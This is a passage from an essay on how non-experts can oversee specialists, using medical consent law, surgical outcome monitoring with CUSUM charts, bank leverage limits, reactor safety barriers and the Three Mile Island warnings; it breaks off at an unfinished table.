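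*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish case whose rule also applies in England, ended the medical profession's power to decide which risks patients should be told about. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her. The obstetrician thought the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with cerebral palsy.

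The Supreme Court of the United Kingdom held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. What other doctors would have told the patient no longer determines what a doctor must disclose.

Obstetricians are better than their patients at the technical judgement of estimating the chance of stuck shoulders, the harm that might follow and the dangers of a caesarean. But deciding which of those dangers to accept is a value judgement, and medical training gives a doctor no special authority over it. Montgomery's obstetrician had made both judgements. She expected that her patients would choose differently if they had the same facts, which suggests that the disagreement was about values. *Loper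 Bright* divided the work in a similar way, with judges taking back a question on which the specialists had no special skill and leaving them the technical ones.

The line is not always this clear. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors still decide, under the *Bolam* approach, which treatments are reasonable alternatives. If ten treatments exist and a doctor responsibly judges that only four are suitable, she need not discuss the other six. The patient therefore chooses from the doctor's list, using the doctor's figures. Reactor licensing separates the two judgements even less, since the NRC both estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

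### Lay members of the General Medical Council

The need for value judgements is also the best argument for putting laypeople on the bodies that regulate doctors. A lay member may not know whether a surgeon tied a knot correctly, but can judge whether a doctor who lied to a patient should keep practising.

The General Medical Council (GMC) began in 1858 with no lay members and got its first in 1926. By 1996, 25 of its 104 members were lay. A reform in 2003 gave lay members 14 of 35 seats, and since 2009 they have held half. The last change followed an inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered about 250 of his patients. Its chair, Dame Janet Smith, concluded in 2004 that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests before patients' safety, and she wanted members elected by doctors to lose their majority.

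There is little evidence about what the lay members have changed. Comparing the GMC's record before and after 2009 would mix several reforms, because the GMC lowered its standard of proof in disciplinary cases in 2008, and in 2012 it set up a separate tribunal service and began regular checks on every doctor. American states offer a better test because their medical boards differ. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared boards between 1993 and 2003. Public oversight had no apparent effect on how often boards disciplined doctors, but boards with more staff disciplined them more often. This result does not support the idea that lay seats alone make a regulator stricter. However, more discipline is not always better, and lay members may affect which cases a board takes seriously without changing the total.

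### Sound reasoning from a false premise

Checking reasons works best when the mistake is in the reasoning. Clancy gives an example from Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open for more than two hours and contributed to the partial melting of the core. The NRC had not classified the valve as "safety-related", which would have brought stricter requirements, because a second valve could block it off. It had not classified the second valve as safety-related either, because the relief valve could isolate it. Someone without an engineering degree could see the flaw in exempting each valve because of the other, but they would have to ask for the reason for each classification and read the two together.

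False premises are much harder to catch. Suppose an application depends on 20 independent technical premises, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one such application in five therefore has at least one false premise, even if its logic is perfect and the applicant is honest. A dishonest applicant can also put a false premise where a layperson is least able to check it.

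The usual reply is that opponents will find the weak premise. Cross-examination relies on this, and some AI researchers hope that two AI systems arguing against each other could help a weaker judge in the same way. An opponent has a strong motive to look for weak premises and needs to find only one. At Yellow Creek nobody objected and a visible gap got through, whereas in the Lewis review independent experts spent a year looking for mistakes. The contrast suggests that challenge can make a large difference.

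How well this works depends on what the opponents can afford, though. An opponent who can investigate only five of the 20 premises, picked at random, has a 25% chance of checking the false one. A good expert would choose better, but experts cost money. Under the new rule, the NRC expects a contested case to take an applicant about 3,025 hours, roughly a year and a half of work for one person, and few citizens' groups can match that. Opponents also miss a false premise that the whole profession believes, unless they can find an expert who doubts it.

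The judge must then recognise a good objection, but may be unable to. In *Bolitho*, the court still considered two opposing opinions logical after a full trial with eight experts. When experts are deadlocked like this, the burden of proof decides the case. Patients bear that burden in a negligence claim, so the Bolithos lost. The same deadlock at a reactor licensing hearing should mean no licence, because the burden there is on the builder. An overseer who cannot tell which expert is right can still decide in advance which side loses if the experts disagree.

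## Judging experts by their results

An overseer who cannot tell which expert is right about a surgeon can still count how many of the surgeon's patients die. Counting takes no medical training, but the count means little unless the overseer also knows how many of the same patients would have died under a competent surgeon, and how much the count could differ from that number by luck.

### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

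The Bristol Royal Infirmary was one of 12 main centres for children's heart surgery in England. A public inquiry needed to know whether the hospital's results between 1984 and 1995 were unusual. In *An initial synthesis of statistical sources concerning the nature and outcomes*, Spiegelhalter (1999) analysed two national sets of records for the inquiry: hospitals' administrative data and a register that surgeons filled in voluntarily. For each kind of operation, age group and period, he used the other 11 centres to estimate how many children would have died within 30 days at a typical centre with Bristol's caseload, allowing for ordinary differences between hospitals. Deaths above this estimate are called excess deaths.

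The excess came from open operations, in which surgeons stop the heart and a machine does its work:

| Records | Period | Death rate at Bristol | Death rate elsewhere | Deaths at Bristol | Estimated excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital data | 1991 to March 1995 | 14% | 7% | 62 | 34 |
| Surgeons' register | 1988 to March 1995 | 14% | 9% | 139 | 47 |

Babies under one fared worst. At the other centres, their death rate in open-heart operations fell from about 20% in the mid-1980s to about 12% in 1995, while Bristol's stayed at 25 to 30% until a new surgeon arrived in 1995. Bristol's results had not got worse, so anyone who compared them only with the hospital's own past would have seen nothing wrong.

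The records did not show how ill each child was and allowed only a rough correction for age, type of operation and period, so Bristol's patients may have been sicker. But Spiegelhalter thought it unlikely that ordinary differences between patients could explain such a large gap. The surgeons' own returns also broadly agreed with the hospitals' data, which supports the finding because different people compiled the two sources for different purposes.

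Bristol was also a small centre, and hospitals that operate more often tend to get better results. Spiegelhalter (2002), in *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery*, estimated that a hospital doing 120 open-heart operations a year on babies would have a death rate 25% lower than one doing 40. He left Bristol out of the estimate so that its results could not create the pattern. Bristol's low volume explained only 12% of its excess deaths among babies in the hospital data, and 17% in the register.

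One other hospital, identified in the records only by a number, had nearly as many excess deaths as Bristol. In the hospital data for all the operations studied, about 32 of its 70 deaths were excess, compared with 33 of 69 at Bristol. Most of its excess deaths were among children over one. Spiegelhalter could not check that hospital's data, so a recording error may explain the excess. But an anaesthetist's warnings had drawn attention to Bristol, and an overseer who waited for such warnings could have missed the other hospital.

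### A running total that raises an alarm

These figures are totals from years of past operations. To notice a problem as it happens, an overseer can keep a CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which is a running total of the difference between observed and expected results. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a set line. Factories used the method first. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it to account for differences in patients' risk.

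Suppose a patient's expected risk of death is p, and the overseer wants to know if the surgeon has doubled the odds of death. The odds are p/(1 − p), and doubling them raises the risk to

q = 2p/(1 + p).

If p is 10%, q is 18.2%. After each operation, the overseer compares how probable the outcome was at the doubled odds with how probable it was at the expected ones:

Patient dies: q/p = 2/(1 + p)

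Patient survives: (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1/(1 + p)

Multiplying these ratios together over many operations would show how strongly the results favour the doubled odds. (Goldman's novice does the same thing when she multiplies the odds of a claim each time an expert endorses it.) Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each patient gets a score:

Death: ln(2/(1 + p)) = ln(2/1.1) = +0.60

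Survival: ln(1/(1 + p)) = ln(1/1.1) = −0.095

It therefore takes a little more than six survivals to cancel out one death. The total starts at zero and never goes below it, because otherwise a surgeon with years of good results could have many bad ones before anybody noticed.

If the odds of death have doubled, each operation adds an average of 0.182 × 0.60 − 0.818 × 0.095, or about 0.031, to the total. At this rate, the total reaches a line at 3 after roughly 100 operations. The actual average number of operations is somewhat lower, because the total cannot fall below zero. In 100 operations at the doubled odds, about 18 patients die, compared with 10 for a competent surgeon.

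The overseer must decide where to set the line. In this example, raising it by one point delays a true alarm by about 33 operations but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. Steiner and colleagues set theirs at 4.5 for a British heart surgery centre where about 6.5% of patients died. If surgery were acceptable, this line would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the alarm would come after an average of 215 operations. A simpler total of actual deaths minus expected deaths, with the same rate of false alarms, would take 485.

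### Allowing for sicker patients

The expected risk has to come from somewhere. Heart surgeons commonly used the Parsonnet score, which combines facts such as a patient's age, diabetes and kidney function. At the centre that Steiner and colleagues studied, the estimated risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%, and the scores varied with it:

| Expected risk of death | Added if the patient dies | Subtracted if the patient survives |
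|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.095 |
| 54% | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The adjustment made a large difference. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, so an unadjusted chart would have shown them doing much better than their colleagues. But trainees got the easier cases, and if an operation went badly, a senior surgeon took over and any death went on the senior surgeon's record. An unadjusted chart would also have raised an alarm about one experienced surgeon in 1994. After adjustment, the results of both the trainees and the experienced surgeon were about as expected.

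Risk adjustment also creates a problem, because surgeons supply some of the information it uses. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries, even though both matter. Steiner and colleagues thought this was sensible, since a surgeon could exaggerate either, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than expected. A more detailed score may therefore be fairer to honest surgeons but easier to manipulate.

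Surgeons can also turn the riskiest patients away. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania and reported in 1996 that 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Surgeons who disliked the reports had a reason to exaggerate. But in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere and also found that surgeons had begun to select their patients. The reports helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but health outcomes got worse overall, particularly for sicker patients. Surgeons might turn away fewer risky patients if a regulator monitored their results confidentially, though a surgeon who could lose a licence might be even more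 careful about whom to accept.

### When the alarms could have sounded

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM to old data from Bristol and found that it could have raised an alarm after the 1991 surgical register was published, several years before the death rate came down. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry listed surgeons' logs, annual summaries and returns to the national register among the statistics available to Bristol's clinicians at the time. A simple chart of death rates at the 12 centres shows that Bristol's rate for babies was unusually high, so evaluating the evidence did not require advanced statistics.

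Police arrested Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, in 1998. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the same method could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data and on whom they compared him with. The 12-year difference shows how much the timing of an alarm depends on the expected number of deaths, which somebody has to choose.

Even the 1985 alarm was only theoretical, because no one had data on the death rates of family doctors' patients. Judging experts by their results is also slow, since it can only detect harm that has already happened. According to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004), the first patient to die after the alarm would have been Shipman's 65th victim.

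The statistics were accurate once someone collected them. In 2001 Richard Baker compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local doctors. He estimated 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 and over, almost exactly the number of victims of that age that the public inquiry confirmed a year later.

Monitoring of children's heart surgery has improved a good deal since Bristol. Hospitals in England and Wales must now submit their records, and outsiders validate them every year, according to *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery*. *Real time monitoring of risk-adjusted paediatric cardiac surgery outcomes* (Pagel, Utley and colleagues, 2018) describes how three British centres began to track their own results with a variable life-adjusted display, a chart of expected deaths minus actual ones. Laypeople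 can read this chart easily, but in simulations reported in *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016), a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detected changes much better. A hospital board could reasonably use the simple chart to discuss results and the CUSUM to trigger an alarm.

### False alarms among family doctors

The inquiry into Shipman's murders asked researchers at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring could catch someone like him. They tested a CUSUM, a running total of deaths above the expected number, on the records of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, exceeded the alarm threshold.

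The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of them in West Sussex. Even after allowing for age and sex, their patients' death rates were 45 to 139% above the county average, and the doctors with more nursing-home deaths had higher rates. Two experienced doctors reviewed the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care. In 39 cases, however, the notes contained too little information for either reviewer to say whether they would have signed the death certificate.

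The innocent explanation is much more likely, although the reviewers knew whose records they were reading and, as Billett and colleagues point out, a high death rate in a nursing home may be a sign of bad care. But the investigation was slow and expensive, and it covered only five doctors for one year each. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If the same proportion crossed the alarm threshold, investigators would have to clear about 300 innocent doctors, and they might become less thorough after the first hundred. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further, starting with the quality of the data and the mix of patients.

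Since 2004, British patients have registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor. This makes monitoring harder, because the deaths one doctor causes are mixed with deaths among the other doctors' patients.

An overseer should also choose the test before seeing the results. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in 2000 after a run of deaths. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven tests to its 371 transplants, using a death rate of 15% as the benchmark where a test needed one. The actual rate was 21%. By the end of the series, three tests indicated too many deaths and four did not, so the hospital's critics and defenders could each have found a respectable test to support them. The chance of a false alarm at some point in the series ranged from 0.2% to 28%, depending on the test. Spiegelhalter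 and colleagues also chose their test for Bristol after the event, but Bristol had so many excess deaths that the choice probably matters less.

### When there are too few failures to count

Results are a good guide when they are frequent, visible to the overseer, attributable to the person being judged and hard to manipulate. Heart surgery results meet all four conditions fairly well, although surgeons can improve their results by avoiding high-risk patients. The deaths of Harold Shipman's patients were frequent enough but not visible to any overseer.

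Frequency here means the number of failures, not the number of attempts. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, calculated that an overseer who wants a 90% chance of detecting a doubled death rate needs enough operations to expect 16 deaths at the normal rate. That takes 160 operations if the normal rate is 10%, and 1,600 if it is 1%. The CUSUM has the same limitation. With the line at 3 and doubled odds of failure, the same rough calculation gives:

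| What the overseer counts | Expected failure rate | Trials before the alarm | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths after heart operations | 10% | about 100 operations | 18 |
| Days when a bank's losses exceed its model's limit | 1% | about 800 trading days | 16 |
| Reactor accidents that damage the core | 0.01% | about 78,000 reactor-years | 16 |

The second row describes backtesting, which bank regulators have used since the 1990s to check models of trading risk. A bank's value at risk is usually the trading loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. The regulator compares this figure with the bank's actual results over 250 trading days, about a year. Days with larger losses are called exceptions, and a correct model should have two or three. Under the international rules, a bank with four or fewer exceptions passes. A bank with more may have to hold extra capital, and if there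 are ten or more, the regulator presumes that the model is wrong.

A regulator can run this test without understanding the model, but the test is weak. Suppose losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, twice as often as they should. The bank would average five exceptions a year, but about 44% of the time it would have four or fewer and pass. The regulator can't easily allow fewer exceptions, because a correct model already fails about 11% of the time. If the regulator used four years of data and allowed up to 14 exceptions, it would fail a correct model about 8% of the time and pass the bad one about 10% of the time. By then, though, the bank may have changed both its model and what it trades.

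Backtesting also counts a day when the bank loses slightly more than the limit the same as a day when it loses ten times as much. And good results in a year of calm markets are weak evidence that the model will work in a crisis, when the regulator most needs it to be right. Backtesting is still a better check than regulators have on models of loan defaults, like the German ones, which produce a result once a year instead of once a day.

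Counting accidents is a nearly hopeless way to judge reactor safety. One common benchmark is that damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take 78,000 reactor-years. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 in total, and at the fleet's present size, collecting 78,000 would take nearly two centuries. By then, there would have been about 16 core-damage accidents at the doubled rate, and the problem would already be obvious without statistical analysis.

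An overseer can't learn much from the existing record either. At the benchmark rate, 20,000 reactor-years should have produced two accidents. Leaving aside smaller incidents such as the one at Fermi 1, there have been three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, three or more would happen about a third of the time. But Fukushima damaged three reactors, so an overseer could also count five damaged cores. Five or more would happen only about 5% of the time if the failures were independent, but the same tsunami hit all three Fukushima reactors. The total also mixes reactors of very different designs and ages, so an overseer can learn even less from it about any particular plant.

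Serious reactor accidents are rare, so regulators rely on probabilistic risk assessment despite its guesswork. They can also count precursors, which are near misses that share some of a serious accident's causes and happen much more often. But an engineer has to judge how close each near miss came to an accident, so a lay overseer who counts them still relies on experts, whereas a hospital director can count deaths without help.

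## Fixed limits that work without understanding

An overseer who cannot count failures or check an expert's estimates can still limit the damage if the expert is wrong. A financial regulator can cap how much a bank borrows, whatever the bank's models show. A nuclear regulator can require a containment building around a reactor even if the engineers calculate that the core will almost never melt. To enforce such a limit, the overseer needs one or two facts and the authority to act on them, but somebody must first make the hard judgement of where to set it.

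### How a cap on borrowing works

The simplest limit on a bank is the leverage ratio, which compares its capital with its total assets and ignores how risky the assets are. The ratio is also the percentage fall in the value of the assets that would wipe out the capital. A bank with a ratio of 3% has about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a 3% fall is enough. If it had $15 of assets for every dollar of capital, it would take a fall of just under 7%.

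Smaller losses also do damage. Take a bank with $33 of assets, $32 of debt and $1 of capital. If its assets lose 1% of their value, its capital drops to 67 cents and its leverage rises to 49 to 1. To get back to 33 to 1 without raising new capital, it has to sell nearly a third of its assets. After the same 1% loss, a bank that started at 15 to 1 would have to sell about a seventh of its assets to get back to that ratio. Some of the research reviewed in *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, suggested that sales like these push prices down and force further sales. The regulators and market participants GAO interviewed disagreed about whether this had happened in the crisis.

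A bank can look safe on a risk-weighted measure even if it has little capital relative to its total assets. Suppose it has $3 of capital and $100 of assets, with an average risk weight of 30%. Its risk-weighted ratio is 10%, but its leverage ratio is only 3%. This is roughly how Bear Stearns met its capital standard while borrowing heavily.

### The evidence for simple rules

A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze to the frisbee stays about the same. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that bank regulators should also use simpler rules. The international rulebook had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010, and a large bank's models could contain several million estimated numbers. Banks often estimated these from data covering less than one cycle of boom and crisis. With so little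 data, a complex model easily fits chance patterns instead of real ones.

One test used artificial share prices generated from a known formula. With less than about two years of data, a simple model predicted volatility better than the correct model, which had the same form as the formula, because the correct model had more numbers to estimate. It needed more than 400 years of daily data to beat a much simpler model.

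They also looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the crisis. Before the crisis, those 37 did not differ significantly from the survivors in their risk-weighted capital ratios, but they had significantly lower leverage ratios, by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

But in a sample of 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. This may be because small banks' risks are easier to measure. It may also be because American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, so the ones that wanted more risk bought riskier assets instead of borrowing more. If the second explanation is right, the result for the largest banks supports a leverage limit less than it seems to, because many of those banks did not yet face one. That result is also limited because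 all of those banks went through the same crisis.

### How a simple limit can encourage risk

Suppose a bank has $4 of capital and must keep a leverage ratio of at least 4%, so it can hold up to $100 of assets. After paying its own lenders, it earns 20 cents a year on $100 of government bonds, or $2 on $100 of risky loans if the borrowers repay. The limit is the same for both, so the bank has a reason to choose the loans.

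The Clearing House, a trade group owned by large banks, complains in American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change* that the leverage ratio treats deposits at the central bank like credit card loans. The group has an interest in looser rules, but the objection is sound. A bank can also move risks off its balance sheet, where a basic leverage ratio doesn't count them. American commercial banks had a leverage limit before 2008, and Citigroup still needed a rescue, partly because of losses on products it had kept off its balance sheet.

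Regulators can reduce the problem by using both kinds of rule. Suppose a bank must have capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets and at least 3% of its total assets. The leverage rule then matters only if the average risk weight is below 37.5%, since 8% of 37.5% is 3%. A bank with mostly risky loans has to meet the higher risk-weighted requirement, but the leverage rule still requires 3% from a bank whose models assign low risk weights to all its assets.

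For the German borrowers that looked safest, the banks' models required €1.90 of capital per €100 of loans, while actual defaults implied €6.10. A 3% floor on those loans would have raised the requirement to €3, about half of what the defaults implied. A real leverage ratio applies to the whole bank, so the banks might already have met it with the capital they held against riskier loans.

### What the SEC changed in 2004

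Many accounts of the 2008 crisis blame the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for removing a cap on borrowing when it created a voluntary program for investment banks. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the firms' brokerage arms previously had to either keep debt below 15 times their net capital or hold net capital of at least $250,000 or 2% of certain amounts, mostly owed by customers, whichever was greater. The new program set no leverage limit, and Bear Stearns's leverage reached about 33 to 1.

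In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former senior SEC official, wrote that the large firms could not have borrowed so much under the old rules without substantially more capital. Newspapers and several prominent economists repeated versions of this claim. In *Reading About the Financial Crisis*, the economist Andrew Lo (2012) replied that the 15-to-1 test covered only unsecured debt and did not apply to the large firms, which used the 2% test. The 33-to-1 figure is also a different ratio, that of the whole group's assets to its shareholders' equity.

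GAO reached a similar conclusion. It found that neither the brokerage arms nor their parent companies had faced an explicit leverage limit of this kind before or after 2004. It also published the parents' ratios of assets to equity:

| | 1998 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
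| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Three of the four had more leverage in 1998 than in 2006, so the old rules allowed high borrowing. But all four had more in 2007 than in 2004, and 1998 is a poor benchmark for safe borrowing because the collapse of a heavily indebted hedge fund frightened regulators that year.

The SEC did loosen the rules for calculating a brokerage's net capital. A brokerage had to subtract a safety margin for risky holdings, and after 2004 it could work out that margin with its own models. Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, points out that the SEC expected these deductions to fall by about 40%. If a brokerage with $10 billion of capital had been deducting $4 billion, the change would add $1.6 billion to its net capital without making it any safer. Its parent could then move that money into other businesses and borrow against it.

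SEC staff told GAO that the firms generally did not use the change to take larger positions. Sirri (2009), who ran the SEC division responsible, told the Senate that each brokerage also had to keep at least $5 billion of capital before deductions, and that none fell below that amount. Kwak accepts that the effect on borrowing is unknown and may have been small.

On this evidence, the SEC relaxed a different calculation rather than abolishing a 15-to-1 limit that had been restraining these firms, and the effect of the change is uncertain. The SEC could have capped the borrowing of the whole groups when it began to supervise them but decided not to, partly because a simple cap treats all assets as equally risky and encourages firms to move risks off the balance sheet.

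### Leverage rules in 2026

The international minimum leverage ratio is 3%, with an extra buffer for the largest banks. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a ratio of more than 7% would have been needed to protect the world's largest banks in the 2008 crisis, and that about 4% would have struck the best balance between missed failures and false alarms. International rules also prevent banks from using their own models to reduce risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give.

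American regulators have recently loosened their version of the limit. The largest banking groups previously had to meet a leverage ratio of 5%, and their main bank subsidiaries 6%. Under a rule that was approved in November 2025 and took effect on 1 April 2026, both must meet 3% plus half of a surcharge that depends on the group's size and importance. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025) reports that the addition is capped at 1% for the subsidiaries. A subsidiary whose leverage once had to stay below about 17 to 1 can therefore go to 25 to 1.

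Banking Dive reports that required capital falls by less than 2%, or about $13 billion, for the groups, but by an average of 28% for their subsidiaries. The groups' other capital rules probably explain the difference. As in 2004, a parent may be able to move capital out of a subsidiary and use it elsewhere, though this time the parent also has a leverage limit. The OCC (2025) says that the leverage ratio should be a backstop to risk-based rules and should not discourage banks from low-risk business. Haldane and Madouros thought that for the largest banks the leverage ratio should, if anything, take priority over risk-based rules.

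The risk-based rules are changing too. In March 2026 regulators withdrew a 2023 plan and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which supports the new proposals. In June, BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's proposal aimed to reduce the capital that large banks must hold. By 1 December, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise both these rules and the surcharge, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The leverage rule uses part of the surcharge, so the leverage limit will change if that part does.

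### Barriers around a reactor

Defence in depth applies the same idea to engineering. In a typical reactor, the fuel is sealed in metal tubes inside a steel vessel, and a containment building of steel and concrete surrounds the vessel. Each barrier is there in case the experts were wrong about the one inside it. At Three Mile Island about half of the core melted, but the containment building, which had no counterpart at Chernobyl, kept in nearly all of the dangerous material.

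Regulators also require that no single failure can disable an essential safety system. An inspector can check this without estimating any probabilities, by assuming that each part in turn has failed and asking whether the system would still work. The emergency cooling system described earlier would fail this test because both of its pumps depend on one electricity supply.

But adding a second supply would only reduce the whole system's failure rate from about one in 16,000 demands to one in 20,000, because a shared cause is more likely to disable both pumps than the supply is to fail. The single-failure rule requires the owner to guard against the supply failing, but not against the more likely shared cause. At Fukushima, the tsunami left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators able to supply power.

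Extra barriers cost money to build, test and maintain, and they can cause accidents of their own. At the Fermi 1 reactor, the fuel melted after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure.

One barrier can also hide the failure of another. If three independent barriers each fail one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. If one has stopped working without anyone noticing, the risk is 100 times higher, but the plant still runs normally. Overseers therefore need to test each barrier separately.

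### When to stop a drug trial

A company testing a drug, or the doctors who believe in it, may want to stop the trial when the results look best. Suppose researchers check the results five times and stop as soon as they see a difference that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. A worthless drug would then pass about 14% of the time.

A stopping rule prevents this by fixing the number of checks and the threshold for each in advance. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common version, requires a result at the first of five checks to be so strong that chance would produce it about once in 200,000 trials. By the last check, a result that chance would produce once in 24 trials is enough. An independent committee usually sees the results while the researchers do not. Its members need statistical help to design the rule, but afterwards they mostly have to compare each result with its threshold.

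Trials can also set a limit on harm. In the 1980s doctors often gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that seemed to precede sudden death. In 1989 researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving both drugs after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The researchers did not have to explain why the drugs were killing people before stopping them.

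Committees still use judgement, and most treat the lines as strong advice. Results are more likely to cross the line for benefit when chance has made the drug look better than it is, so a trial that stops early for benefit tends to exaggerate how well the drug works. A committee may let a trial continue past that line to learn about side effects.

### Deciding where the limit goes and when to waive it

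Even a simple limit depends on technical choices that a layperson may not notice. The single-failure rule protects only the systems that someone has classified as essential, and at Three Mile Island the regulator had left out the valve that stuck open. A leverage ratio depends on what counts as capital and as an asset. Specialists usually make these choices, often with advice from the regulated industry.

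A limit is also hardest to keep when keeping it requires a large sacrifice. The Hanford reactors kept running without the empty zones that advisers wanted, because the government needed plutonium. Some waivers are reasonable, because a rule written for normal times can do harm in an emergency. In April 2020, when the pandemic had filled banks with government bonds and central bank deposits, the Federal Reserve let the largest banking groups leave both out of their leverage ratios. The waiver ended on 31 March 2021 as planned, although banks lobbied for more time. In 2025 regulators considered a permanent exemption for certain government bonds but decided against it, according to *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*, and lowered the required ratio instead.

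## Warnings that reached the overseer and were not acted on

SEC staff saw the danger in subprime mortgages more than a year before Bear Stearns collapsed, but did not press the firm to prepare for it. Still, a memo that turned out to be right does not prove that anyone ignored a known danger. The person who received it may not have understood it, or may have had no power to act. The accident at Three Mile Island is a good case for telling these possibilities apart, because investigators questioned both the engineers who wrote the warnings and the people who received them.

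### What the operators at Three Mile Island saw

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Steam generators remove heat from the reactor's cooling water. With less heat removed, the cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the pumps stopped. The fuel still gave off about 6% as much heat as before, so the core needed water to cool it. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and the cooling system lost more than a third of its water in the first 100 minutes.

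A light in the control room led the operators to think that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the electric power used to open the valve was off. The plant's owner had installed the light in response to a warning a year earlier, when the valve stuck open, but the light could not detect that fault.

The operators also misread the gauge they trusted most. The pressuriser, a tank partly full of water and partly of steam, controls the pressure in the cooling system. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to watch its water level, because a high level meant the reactor had enough water. This is true as long as the rest of the system is full. With the valve open, the pressure fell until water began to boil inside the reactor. The steam pushed water from the reactor into the pressuriser,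 so the level rose while the system was emptying.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. When they saw a high water level, they cut the flow within a few minutes to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

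Other readings pointed to a leak. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and the plant's procedures required operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But a small leak had kept the pipe above 130°F for weeks, so the operators were used to it. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and a supervisor testified that at least 52 were lit even on ordinary days. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Someone finally closed the backup valve at 6:22, and witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was.

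The operators had the readings and the authority to act on them, so this part of the accident was a failure to understand the readings. NRC inspectors concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed the procedure for a loss of coolant, but for two hours the operators did not know they were losing coolant. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that they had been trained to cut the flow when they saw those symptoms. The commission blamed both the training and the operators' own decisions. If the training was wrong, the more important question is whether anyone already knew.

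### Eighteen months of warnings

Several people had. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so no harm followed. Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated. At least five people then raised the problem:

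| Date | Who raised it | Who heard about it | What happened |
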